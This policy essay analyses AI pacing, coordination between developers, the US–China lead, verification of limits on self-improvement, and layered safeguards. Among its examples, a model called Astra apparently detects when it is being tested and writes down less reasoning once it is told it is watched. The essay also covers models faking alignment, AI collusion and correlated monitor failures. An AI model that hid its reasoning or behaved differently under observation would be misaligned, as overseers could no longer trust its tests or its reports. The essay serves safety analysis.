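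### Whether capability is outrunning safety work

The argument for pacing has three premises: capability is growing faster than the ability to make it safe, extra time would help if people used it well, and coordination would keep careful developers from losing to careless ones.

There is good evidence that AI is speeding up AI development. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Progress may not have grown in proportion to code, but METR found in November that AI was making Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast. This is close to the doubling at which Anthropic may classify a model as highly capable under its scaling policy, though the policy also requires signs of further acceleration.

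It is less clear that this will turn into an explosion. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* collects the doubts. In September Ramez Naam argued that AI could automate only short pieces of the research process, and that each further gain would take exponentially more money and computing power. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that progress has accelerated but find that each unit of progress now costs more. If they are right, the acceleration may level off once companies run out of chips or money.

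Safety research may be speeding up as well. Fist and Khan describe an experiment in which Anthropic's models worked on an open problem in AI safety. The models improved performance by 97%, while two human researchers with a similar amount of time managed 23%. No common scale measures progress in both safety and capability, so nobody can show directly that one is advancing faster than the other.

Tests of Astra provide better evidence for the first premise. Testers found that Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, so its good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. When Astra was told that people were reading its chain of thought, the written log of its reasoning, it wrote down much less of that reasoning. In both cases, a gain in capability made an existing safety method less reliable. Developers would therefore need better methods just to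 maintain the same level of assurance, even without an explosion in AI progress.

### What the extra time is for

Proposals to pause AI go back to at least 2023, but Amodei thinks they made little sense then because models were too simple to deceive or attack anyone coherently. Studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight", and believes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Bostrom's model of when to launch superintelligence also supports a pause late in development.

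The measures so far are much smaller than a year or two, since it would take eight or nine six-week delays to add up to one year. Anthropic does seem to be using the time. It has fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security, and is now moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. This second group is about 2% of the 5,567 employees LinkedIn listed in July, though presumably a larger share of Anthropic's researchers. Fixing vulnerabilities makes models harder to steal, but it isn't evidence that Anthropic has made faster progress on alignment.

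Time also helps people outside the companies. Leicht's example is Mythos, an Anthropic model with advanced hacking skills. Attackers gain the advantage if somebody releases an equally capable free model before defenders have repaired the flaws Mythos exposed. Likewise, Congress can't regulate models well if passing a bill takes longer than a model generation. Leicht therefore thinks someone could oppose every substantive safety rule and still support pacing.

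This leads to an argument for pacing that doesn't depend on wanting less AI. *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (Rao, 2026) argues that pacing speeds progress in the long run: "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". Leicht suggests one way this could happen. Very rapid progress may frighten politicians into shutting down a laboratory or taking control of the industry, and a steadier pace would make this less likely.

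Suppose that, without pacing, there is a 20% chance of a crackdown that stops progress for five of the next ten years. Expected progress is then 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5, or nine years' worth. Pacing that removed this chance would break even if it slowed progress by 10%, and would increase total progress if it slowed it by less. So the argument supports light pacing if a crackdown is fairly likely, but it doesn't support halving the rate of progress, which someone worried about extinction might well want.

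### Slowing down together

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports a growing consensus among AI's builders that they may soon need to slow down, but that no laboratory can risk doing so alone. Anthropic, however, announced its delays alone, and its shares rose by about 7% when the market opened. This is weak evidence against the claim that any restraint would be ruinous, since it is one morning's price, and investors may have been relieved that the delay was only six weeks or reassured about the company's security. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, goes further. According to The New Indian Express, he holds that the two leading companies need nobody's permission to slow down, and that the prospect of lawsuits already makes them pay for misaligned models.

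Sacks is right that Anthropic and OpenAI could slow down more than they have. But lawsuits come after the damage, and The New Indian Express adds that nobody can insure against a catastrophe. Two chief executives similarly argued that customers will abandon agents that misbehave, but the OpenAI models attacked organisations that were not OpenAI's customers.

Agreement among the companies faces two further obstacles. American competition law may treat a pact between rivals to hold back their products as collusion, so Amodei wants the government to grant an exemption. The companies also disagree about who would gain, since an equal slowdown would preserve the leaders' positions and deny the others a chance to catch up. In August the heads of Meta, Nvidia and xAI each called Trump to oppose a proposed self-regulatory body, arguing that it would entrench the top three laboratories, and the plan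 was abandoned.

Six companies signed the accord, but it is only morally binding, so breaking it carries no legal penalty. A company that expects a rival to break it has little reason to keep it when doing so requires a large sacrifice. Amodei's November principles would solve this within the United States, because the government could block a careless company's model and a careful company would no longer fear losing to it.

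### Keeping a lead over China

American law would not slow AI development in China. Amodei wants the United States to try to coordinate with China while keeping export controls on chips, and he rejects a complete halt partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". In a paper on two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI and should not waste their advantage.

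Whether both aims are possible depends on the size of the lead. Suppose America is six months ahead and both countries would otherwise advance at the same rate. If American developers slowed down by a quarter, they would lose three months of their lead each year, so it would run out in two years. A one-month lead would run out in four months. Export controls that also slowed China by a quarter would preserve the lead, whatever its size.

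People disagree widely about how far the West is ahead of China. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks China is too far behind for pacing to endanger Western leadership. Leicht also considers the lead large enough that Congress might act without a deal with China. Hot Air, however, cites an index on which a Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is 0.6 points behind OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. One index is a poor measure of the lead, especially as companies may have stronger unreleased models. The size of the lead still matters, because a policy that would be safe with a year's lead could be reckless if the lead is only a month.

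Measures that protect the American lead also make an agreement with China harder. Amodei has called for tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, and for action against distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers. After the September essay, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI. The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" and an attempt to preserve American dominance.

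The New Indian Express makes a similar criticism using the race model of Roussel and colleagues, in which a leader may pause while the country behind sprints. In the model, the race ends when the country behind becomes more worried about catastrophe, and cutting its chip supply does not make it more worried. Yet by the newspaper's count, Amodei gave three paragraphs to chips and one sentence to sharing incident data with Beijing.

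The Chinese government does share some of these worries. Its AI Safety Governance Framework warns of a self-accelerating trend towards recursive self-improvement, and the two countries have since agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. But two days before Amodei's essay, 33 researchers from ByteDance and several Chinese research institutions published a road map towards AI that improves its own successors. An American official could cite the framework to argue for negotiating, or the road map to argue for moving faster.

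Trump rejected the slowdown. He called fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that if China took the lead, "nothing else would matter". A government that believes this has no reason to accept any pace that China might exceed.

Amodei's own doctrine is more balanced but less clear. It puts caution ahead of capability among American companies, because an agency could block a model that failed its requirements. In competition with China, Amodei wants both caution and the lead, and maintains that America is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions without losing the lead. He doesn't say how small the lead would have to become before he would sacrifice one for the other.

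### Checking a limit on self-improvement

The third level of Amodei's proposed agreements with China is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, which he compares to SALT, the arms control talks in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missiles. The New Indian Express objects that satellites could count missiles but can't show whether an AI in a data centre is training its successor. It prefers a comparison with the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water but allowed them underground, where other countries couldn't reliably detect them.

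The rate of self-improvement is hard to measure, even with access to a company's private data. METR had such access when it studied Anthropic's acceleration. It could confidently rule out faster growth in computing power as the cause, but it could only guess that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. A treaty that capped the rate of self-improvement would lead to persistent disputes over how to measure it.

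A waiting period is easier to check because it restricts an action. An evaluator with access to a company's records could see whether anyone had used the new model to work on its successor in the first 60 days. Amodei was therefore sensible to propose waiting periods to Congress instead of a maximum rate of progress. Two parts of the rule would still need careful drafting:

- It applies to a "significantly more capable" model. A developer could make ten improvements of 5% each, none of them significant by itself, and end up with a model 63% better. The law would have to compare each model with the last one that had completed its wait.
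- The exceptions for safety work could cover a lot. A model that helps researchers find out why training produces deception might also show them how to train more cheaply, and the records would list the work as safety research.

Both problems are manageable when evaluators can enter the building and question the staff. The Indian Express' summary of Amodei's plan, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, quotes him as saying that evaluators could check compliance "at the level of nuts and bolts". Between countries, getting that access is the main obstacle. Hot Air doubts that any Chinese company would let Western auditors in, and American companies would be just as reluctant to admit Chinese ones.

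Governments could more easily agree to limit something visible from outside, such as the number of chips in large data centres. But Leicht considers limits on such inputs easy to game. For example, a company could report computing power used to generate training data as power used to serve customers. America and China might have to start with a crude limit that both could verify, and accept that it would only partly control what they feared.

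### Who sets the pace

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) thinks Amodei is sincere but objects to letting the industry design its own regulation. He notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing.

Karpf's main example is the embedded evaluator. Amodei had compared the arrangement to banks, where supervisors sometimes work alongside employees. Karpf replies that bank supervisors matter only because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. He also asks who would pay AI evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000. Karpf argues that evaluators who earned a fifth of that for similar work would eventually apply to Anthropic, while those paid the same by people invested in Anthropic would not be independent. He expects something like the relationship between the energy company Enron and its auditor, Arthur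 Andersen, which failed to stop Enron's fraud.

The November principles would address part of this by requiring every frontier company to admit evaluators, either officials or staff of licensed bodies, and by letting the government block a model. But until Congress passes such a law, Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes. METR has already given the public a valuable estimate of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's work, but it can't order the company to slow down. Sacks also complains that METR shares investors and staff with Anthropic, a concern that matters more if the same small group later holds the government's licences.

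A company can sincerely want a rule and also profit from it. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, believes that safety concerns motivate pacing, but argues that pacing would also ease several business problems caused by rapid model improvement. For example, a developer that replaces its best model every few months has little time to earn back what it spent on the old one. The New Indian Express adds that a certificate system tends to preserve the current ranking of companies.

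Fixed costs could have this effect even if nobody intended it. Suppose compliance costs $50 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion, but half of revenue for one that takes in $100 million. It therefore matters a great deal which companies the definition of a frontier model covers. Hot Air relays a complaint that model legislation Anthropic circulated in Congress would cover models trained with 10²⁵ operations, about a hundredth of what the largest models now use. California and New York set the threshold at 10²⁶. Amodei says the rules he supports apply entirely or disproportionately to frontier companies. If the complaint is accurate, Anthropic should raise the threshold, and it would lose nothing by doing so if it only wants to restrain the frontier.

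Other parts of the proposal are hard to explain as self-interest. A company trying to capture its regulator would usually want one weak federal law to replace stricter state laws, and protection from lawsuits if it complied. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei rejecting both. Amodei wants any federal law mainly to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care.

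Anthropic's own wait is 14 days, and it is asking the law to impose one four to six times as long. A company that feared losing to less careful rivals would do this, and so would one that wanted credit for caution without giving up much. Anthropic could make its motive clearer by promising to adopt the full 60 days if its closest rivals did the same.

### Stopping instead of slowing

Many critics think pacing is much too weak. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters called for a ban on recursive self-improvement. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a bill that would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI. Casar argues that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control".

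Soares compares AI development to a bridge. If engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it at once. The comparison is persuasive because the people in danger have not agreed to take the risk. But closing a bridge leaves people no worse off than they were before it existed, while stopping AI might leave people to die of diseases it could have cured.

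Amodei gives three reasons against stopping: authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, people would lose great benefits, and he believes that developers can build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He and his critics differ mainly over the third reason. Suppose each new generation of AI carries a 5% chance of catastrophe. The total risk over ten generations is about 40%, even if developers take twice as long over each one. Slowing down reduces the total only if the extra time makes each generation safer. If it cut the risk per generation to 2%, the total would fall to about 18%.

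Amodei expects careful work to reduce the risk. Mowshowitz calls this an operational excellence theory and accepts that safeguards solve most problems with today's systems. Soares thinks security measures and oversight would be futile against machines that were rapidly improving themselves. He considers time spent between generations wasted and thinks the only useful limit is one on total capability.

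A halt at that limit would sacrifice less than people often assume. Rodriguez points out that companies could stop building more powerful models tomorrow and everyone could go on using the current ones, which scientists and businesses have barely begun to exploit. Supporters of a halt would still have to say where the limit is. Nobody can yet test reliably whether a model is, in Casar's phrase, "too powerful for humans to control", as the people who examined Astra discovered. Like pacing, a ban would also require China's compliance and a way to verify it.

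The two camps could agree on much of what to do first. Both need evaluators inside companies, a government with the power to block a model, and a way to verify what other countries are doing. They would disagree about when to let development continue. Amodei would let a developer proceed once it met the requirements for the next threshold, while Casar and Sanders would never allow development past superintelligence. Amodei could narrow the difference by stating what evidence would convince him that AI can't be made safe, since Anthropic's promise to stop depends on a belief that only Anthropic can revise.

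## Many layers instead of one doctrine

Racing, deterrence, responsible scaling and pacing each organise strategy around one idea. The main alternative is a portfolio, in which people pursue many measures at once without relying on a single idea to choose between them. Carlsmith takes this approach to the alignment problem. He lists several milestones that would make the problem easier, including a global pause, AI systems that can safely do alignment research, and formal proofs of how a system will behave, and sees no need to pick just one.

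The measures in a portfolio may deal with different problems, as chip controls and vaccine research do. They may also all guard against the same failure, so one can catch what another misses. Engineers call this defence in depth.

### What a layer is worth

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) defines defence in depth as having several protections against a safety failure, so that a system can stay safe even if some of them fail. Nuclear operators, for instance, rely on sound equipment, instruments that detect trouble, and emergency plans in case those fail.

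If three safeguards each fail 10% of the time, and they fail independently, the chance that all three fail together is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%

Three mediocre safeguards are then ten times safer than one good safeguard that fails 1% of the time.

This depends entirely on independence. Suppose a single cause, such as a power cut, defeats all three safeguards in 5% of cases. The chance of joint failure is then at least 5%, however good the safeguards are otherwise. In general,

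chance that all three fail = c + (1 − c) × q³

Here c is the chance of the shared cause, and q is the chance that a safeguard fails independently when the shared cause is absent. If c is 5% and each safeguard still fails 10% of the time in total, q is about 5.3% and all three fail together about 5.01% of the time, fifty times as often as independent safeguards would. Halving q barely changes this rate, but halving c lowers it to about 2.5%.

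AI safeguards can easily fail for the same reason. A model that recognises when people are testing it can pass its safety tests and also behave well during the training meant to correct it. A company losing to a rival may cut testing time, monitoring staff and outside review in the same week. The four layers of the White House Accord are vulnerable to such competitive pressure because none of them is legally binding.

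Software engineers have tested independence directly. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programmers separately wrote programs to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their mistakes had been independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents using 23 models, and also found substantial shared failure.

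*Builder, Defender, Breaker* adds that across many pairs of models, errors become more correlated as the models become more capable. A company that uses one model to write code, another to check it and a third to attack it may therefore get little more protection than a single layer would provide.

### Which alignment techniques fail together

Dung and Mai knew of no earlier work on which AI safety techniques fail together, so they compared seven techniques against seven conditions in which a technique might fail:

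- Safety costs more, usually in performance, than developers are willing to give up.
- AI becomes extremely capable, or its capability jumps suddenly.
- Models learn early in training to fake good behaviour.
- AI systems collude with one another.
- Narrow training makes a model misbehave broadly, as training on insecure code has done.
- Checking a task is not much easier than doing it.
- A model generalises from its alignment training in a dangerous way.

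| Technique | How it works | Conditions in which it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate answers, and training favours the ones they like | 5 |
| AI feedback | An AI rates answers against written principles | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | 6 |
| Debate | Two AIs argue in front of a human judge | 5, and 1 unclear |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and alter a model's internal patterns for concepts such as honesty | 2 |
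| Scientist AI | The system explains and predicts but pursues no goals | 1, and 2 unclear |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks among weaker AIs, then trains them on the combined results | 2 |

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training are cheap and fit the way companies already train models, but they share five weaknesses, so stacking them may add little protection. Scientist AI and iterated amplification avoid most of these weaknesses. However, a Scientist AI would probably be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, and iterated amplification needs a person to break up every task. A developer who wants layers that fail independently may therefore have to give up capability, so choosing layers still involves a trade-off between capability and caution.

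Debate and representation engineering look like the most promising pair. Each covers conditions in which the other may fail, apart from dangerous generalisation, which threatens both. However, Dung and Mai knew of no highly capable system trained through debate.

They also argue that developers should often prefer a less reliable technique if its failures are less correlated with those of the others. For example, suppose an existing safeguard fails 10% of the time. Adding one that fails 5% of the time, but only when the existing one also fails, leaves a joint failure rate of 5%. Adding one that fails 30% of the time, independently of the first, leaves a joint failure rate of 3%.

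Dung and Mai acknowledge that their analysis rests on judgement, not measurement. Each entry in their table means only that the chance of failure is not negligible, so two techniques with the same weakness might still fail on different occasions. Some entries are also doubtful. For example, the table lists iterated amplification as resistant to deception and collusion, but they write in the text that it may be prone to both.

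### What "many layers" leaves open

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". As long as that is true, "many layers" can hide a trade-off as well as any slogan can, because every project counts as a layer and nobody has to give anything up.

A strategy with many layers still has limited money and time. CSBA's *Defense Investment Strategies in an Uncertain World* describes defence strategy as fundamentally about choosing how to use limited resources. The Pentagon has found such choices hard. The Washington think tank CNAS (2020) counted five defence leaders who had announced changing technology priorities over several years. AI, hypersonic weapons, nuclear modernisation and microelectronics had each been "number one" at some point, so an official could have used the announcements to justify almost any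 budget.

Carlsmith's rule is to put extra effort wherever it most improves the expected outcome. In the example with a shared cause, that means addressing the shared cause before improving any single safeguard. The rule is sound, but applying it requires an estimate of how hard the alignment problem is. Two people can both say they are following a portfolio approach while one, who thinks the problem is probably easy, works on ordinary safeguards and the other, who thinks it is probably hard, works on making a pause possible.

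"Many layers" also doesn't specify when the layers together are too weak. A developer with four independent safeguards that each fail 10% of the time has a joint failure rate of 0.01%. If it drops one to meet a launch date and another the following year, the rate rises first to 0.1% and then to 1%. The developer can still truthfully say it has more than one layer of protection, although the risk is a hundred times higher. A developer with a single safeguard could not remove it without noticing.

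Extra layers can also change what people attempt. Sakharov (2026), in *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*, argues that proven protection systems at CERN's Large Hadron Collider restrict physicists but also make more demanding experiments possible. That is a benefit at a collider, where engineers can calculate how much energy a beam holds. An AI developer might likewise treat each new safeguard as permission to build a more capable model, but could not calculate the danger nearly as well.

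### Problems that compete with one another

When the measures in a portfolio address different problems, progress on one can make another worse. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems*, told a Senate subcommittee about five problems that he and his RAND colleague Joel Predd had identified:

1. **Wonder weapons.** AGI might suddenly give one country a decisive weapon, such as a cyberattack that leaves the enemy unable to retaliate in kind.
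2. **Systemic shifts in power.** Countries that adopt AGI well might gain more than the country that invents it.
3. **Empowered nonexperts.** AGI might coach people without training through the steps of making a dangerous weapon.
4. **Artificial entities.** An AGI might act independently in the world, beyond human control.
5. **Instability.** The race to build AGI might itself start a war, perhaps because one country misjudges what another can do.

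Mitre also advised the government to look for "potential pathways to a wonder weapon". This would ease the first problem for the United States by making a rival less likely to surprise it. But it could easily worsen instability, since a rival that learned of the search might speed up its own or attack before the American one succeeded. SMA's *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), a summary of a later talk, reports his warning that progress on one problem may undermine others. He offered the Senate the five problems as a way to evaluate the next defence strategy, but without weights, a strategy could do well on four of them and still lead to war.

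Other RAND researchers have proposed a broader strategy. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient, counter rivals' AI-enabled forces and keep its long-term options open, rather than try to win the race or slow it. This avoids some of the dangers of racing, though a rival might mistake the countermeasures for a wonder weapon.

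*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) compares national AI strategy to a contest with several events and argues that resilience and risk management should be core parts of the strategy. A pentathlon has a scoring table that fixes how far a fast run makes up for bad shooting, but a government would have to write its own. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reduces the list to two conditions: people must keep meaningful agency as they live alongside AI, and the world must stay stable enough for them to arrange this. Two conditions are easier to keep in view than five problems, but they depend on each other, so a government can't secure one before starting on the other.

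In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) think AI will probably compress a century of technological progress into a decade, bringing many "grand challenges" at once. These include AI takeover, new weapons, extreme concentration of power, values that become permanent, the treatment of digital minds, claims to resources in space, damage to people's ability to reason together, and missing out on the benefits.

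Their clearest example of a conflict is the proposal to merge all AGI development into one project. This would reduce the competitive pressure to cut corners on safety, but it would also make it easier for a few people to seize power. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five competing projects each have a 4% chance of losing control of their AI, or about 18% in total, and the chance of a human power grab is 2%. A single project might lower the chance of losing control to 5% but raise the chance of a power grab to 16%. The combined risk is about 20% either way, but a planner who tracked only the risk of losing control would see it fall from 18% to 5%.

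MacAskill and Moorhouse do have a method for deciding what to work on first. They would leave a problem for later if safe superintelligence will be able to solve it in time, and start now on problems that will arise earlier or whose solutions won't stay available. For instance, the United States and China might agree today that whichever of them wins will share power, because each would prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's resources to a 20% chance of having everything. The winner would have no reason to sign such an agreement afterwards.

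This method usefully shortens the list. But it puts AI takeover and concentration of power in the same urgent group, so it doesn't help anyone decide whether to merge the projects.

### Writing the trade-off down

Whether a doctrine has one idea or many layers, its drafters can state the trade-offs openly. Regulators in nuclear power, aviation and AI have done this in several ways, each with a drawback.

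The most direct way to handle conflicting goals is to rank them. MacAskill and Moorhouse show the need for this with an AI instructed to obey both the American Constitution and the President. Without a ranking, it is unclear what the AI should do if the President gives an order that might be unconstitutional, or how sure it should be before refusing. CERN's engineers built a ranking into the ATLAS detector. According to Sakharov, its safety system can override normal operation and automatically put equipment into a safe state.

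American nuclear law ranks safety above cost up to a point. In 1987 a federal appeals court ruled that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission may not consider cost when deciding what "adequate protection" of the public requires, and may consider it only for improvements beyond that level. The rule is rigid because a plant's owner must pay for adequate protection even if the same money would save more lives elsewhere. It also shifts much of the argument to what counts as "adequate", a term Congress never defined.

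A ranking can also lose supporters. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have forbidden developers to release a large model if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and the governor vetoed it, objecting that it targeted models by size and cost instead of by how people used them. The law he signed a year later mainly requires developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. More people could accept this law because, like other incompletely theorised agreements, it left more questions open.

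Naming a decision-maker works when nobody can rank the goals in advance. American aviation rules give the pilot in command final authority over an aircraft's operation. This avoids arguments in an emergency but makes one person's mistake harder to correct. At Tenerife in 1977, a KLM captain began his take-off without clearance while another jumbo jet was still on the runway. His flight engineer asked whether the other plane was clear, and the captain insisted that it was. The planes collided, killing 583 people. Airlines later trained crews to challenge their captains, who kept the final say. An AI company that lets one executive approve a release likewise needs people who can openly challenge that executive.

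A numerical limit makes it possible to tell when the layers together are too weak. For large passenger aircraft, regulators expect any catastrophic system failure to happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours, and they don't allow a single fault to cause one. But people may trust a number that is based on a bad assumption. Before two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly correct a false activation of the plane's automatic trim system, so it rated the failure as less than catastrophic and let the system depend on one sensor.

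CERN had a similar experience in 2008, though nobody died. An electrical fault released several tonnes of helium into the collider's tunnel, and Sakharov notes that the flow was well above the "maximum credible incident" in an earlier risk analysis. AI developers know far less about how their systems fail than aircraft makers or physicists. They would probably do better to publish a rough limit with the assumptions behind it than a precise one that nobody can check.

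Expiry dates force people to reconsider a trade-off. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest temporary limits on claiming resources in space, or limits that begin only after a trigger, such as the start of an intelligence explosion. But opponents can use an expiry date as leverage. Congress authorises the Federal Aviation Administration for only a few years at a time. In July 2011 the authorisation lapsed because of disputes over rural air subsidies and union rules, and the agency sent nearly 4,000 employees home for two weeks. A law that limited AI development until a fixed date would give companies a similar chance to demand concessions, or to wait for the limit to expire.

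Finally, drafters can allow exceptions but require published reasons. An airline that wants an exemption from an FAA safety rule generally has to explain why the exemption would serve the public and how it would keep people as safe as the rule does. The agency then publishes its decision. The FAA asks for petitions at least 120 days in advance. If an AI developer that releases a new model every few months had to wait that long for permission, the model could be out of date by the time permission came.

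In an emergency, pilots can immediately break any rule they need to, but must explain themselves in writing if the FAA asks. A competitor clause could work similarly, allowing the developer to lower a safeguard at once but requiring it to publish its full reasons within days. The developer's rivals would then also learn how much pressure it takes to make it lower a safeguard.
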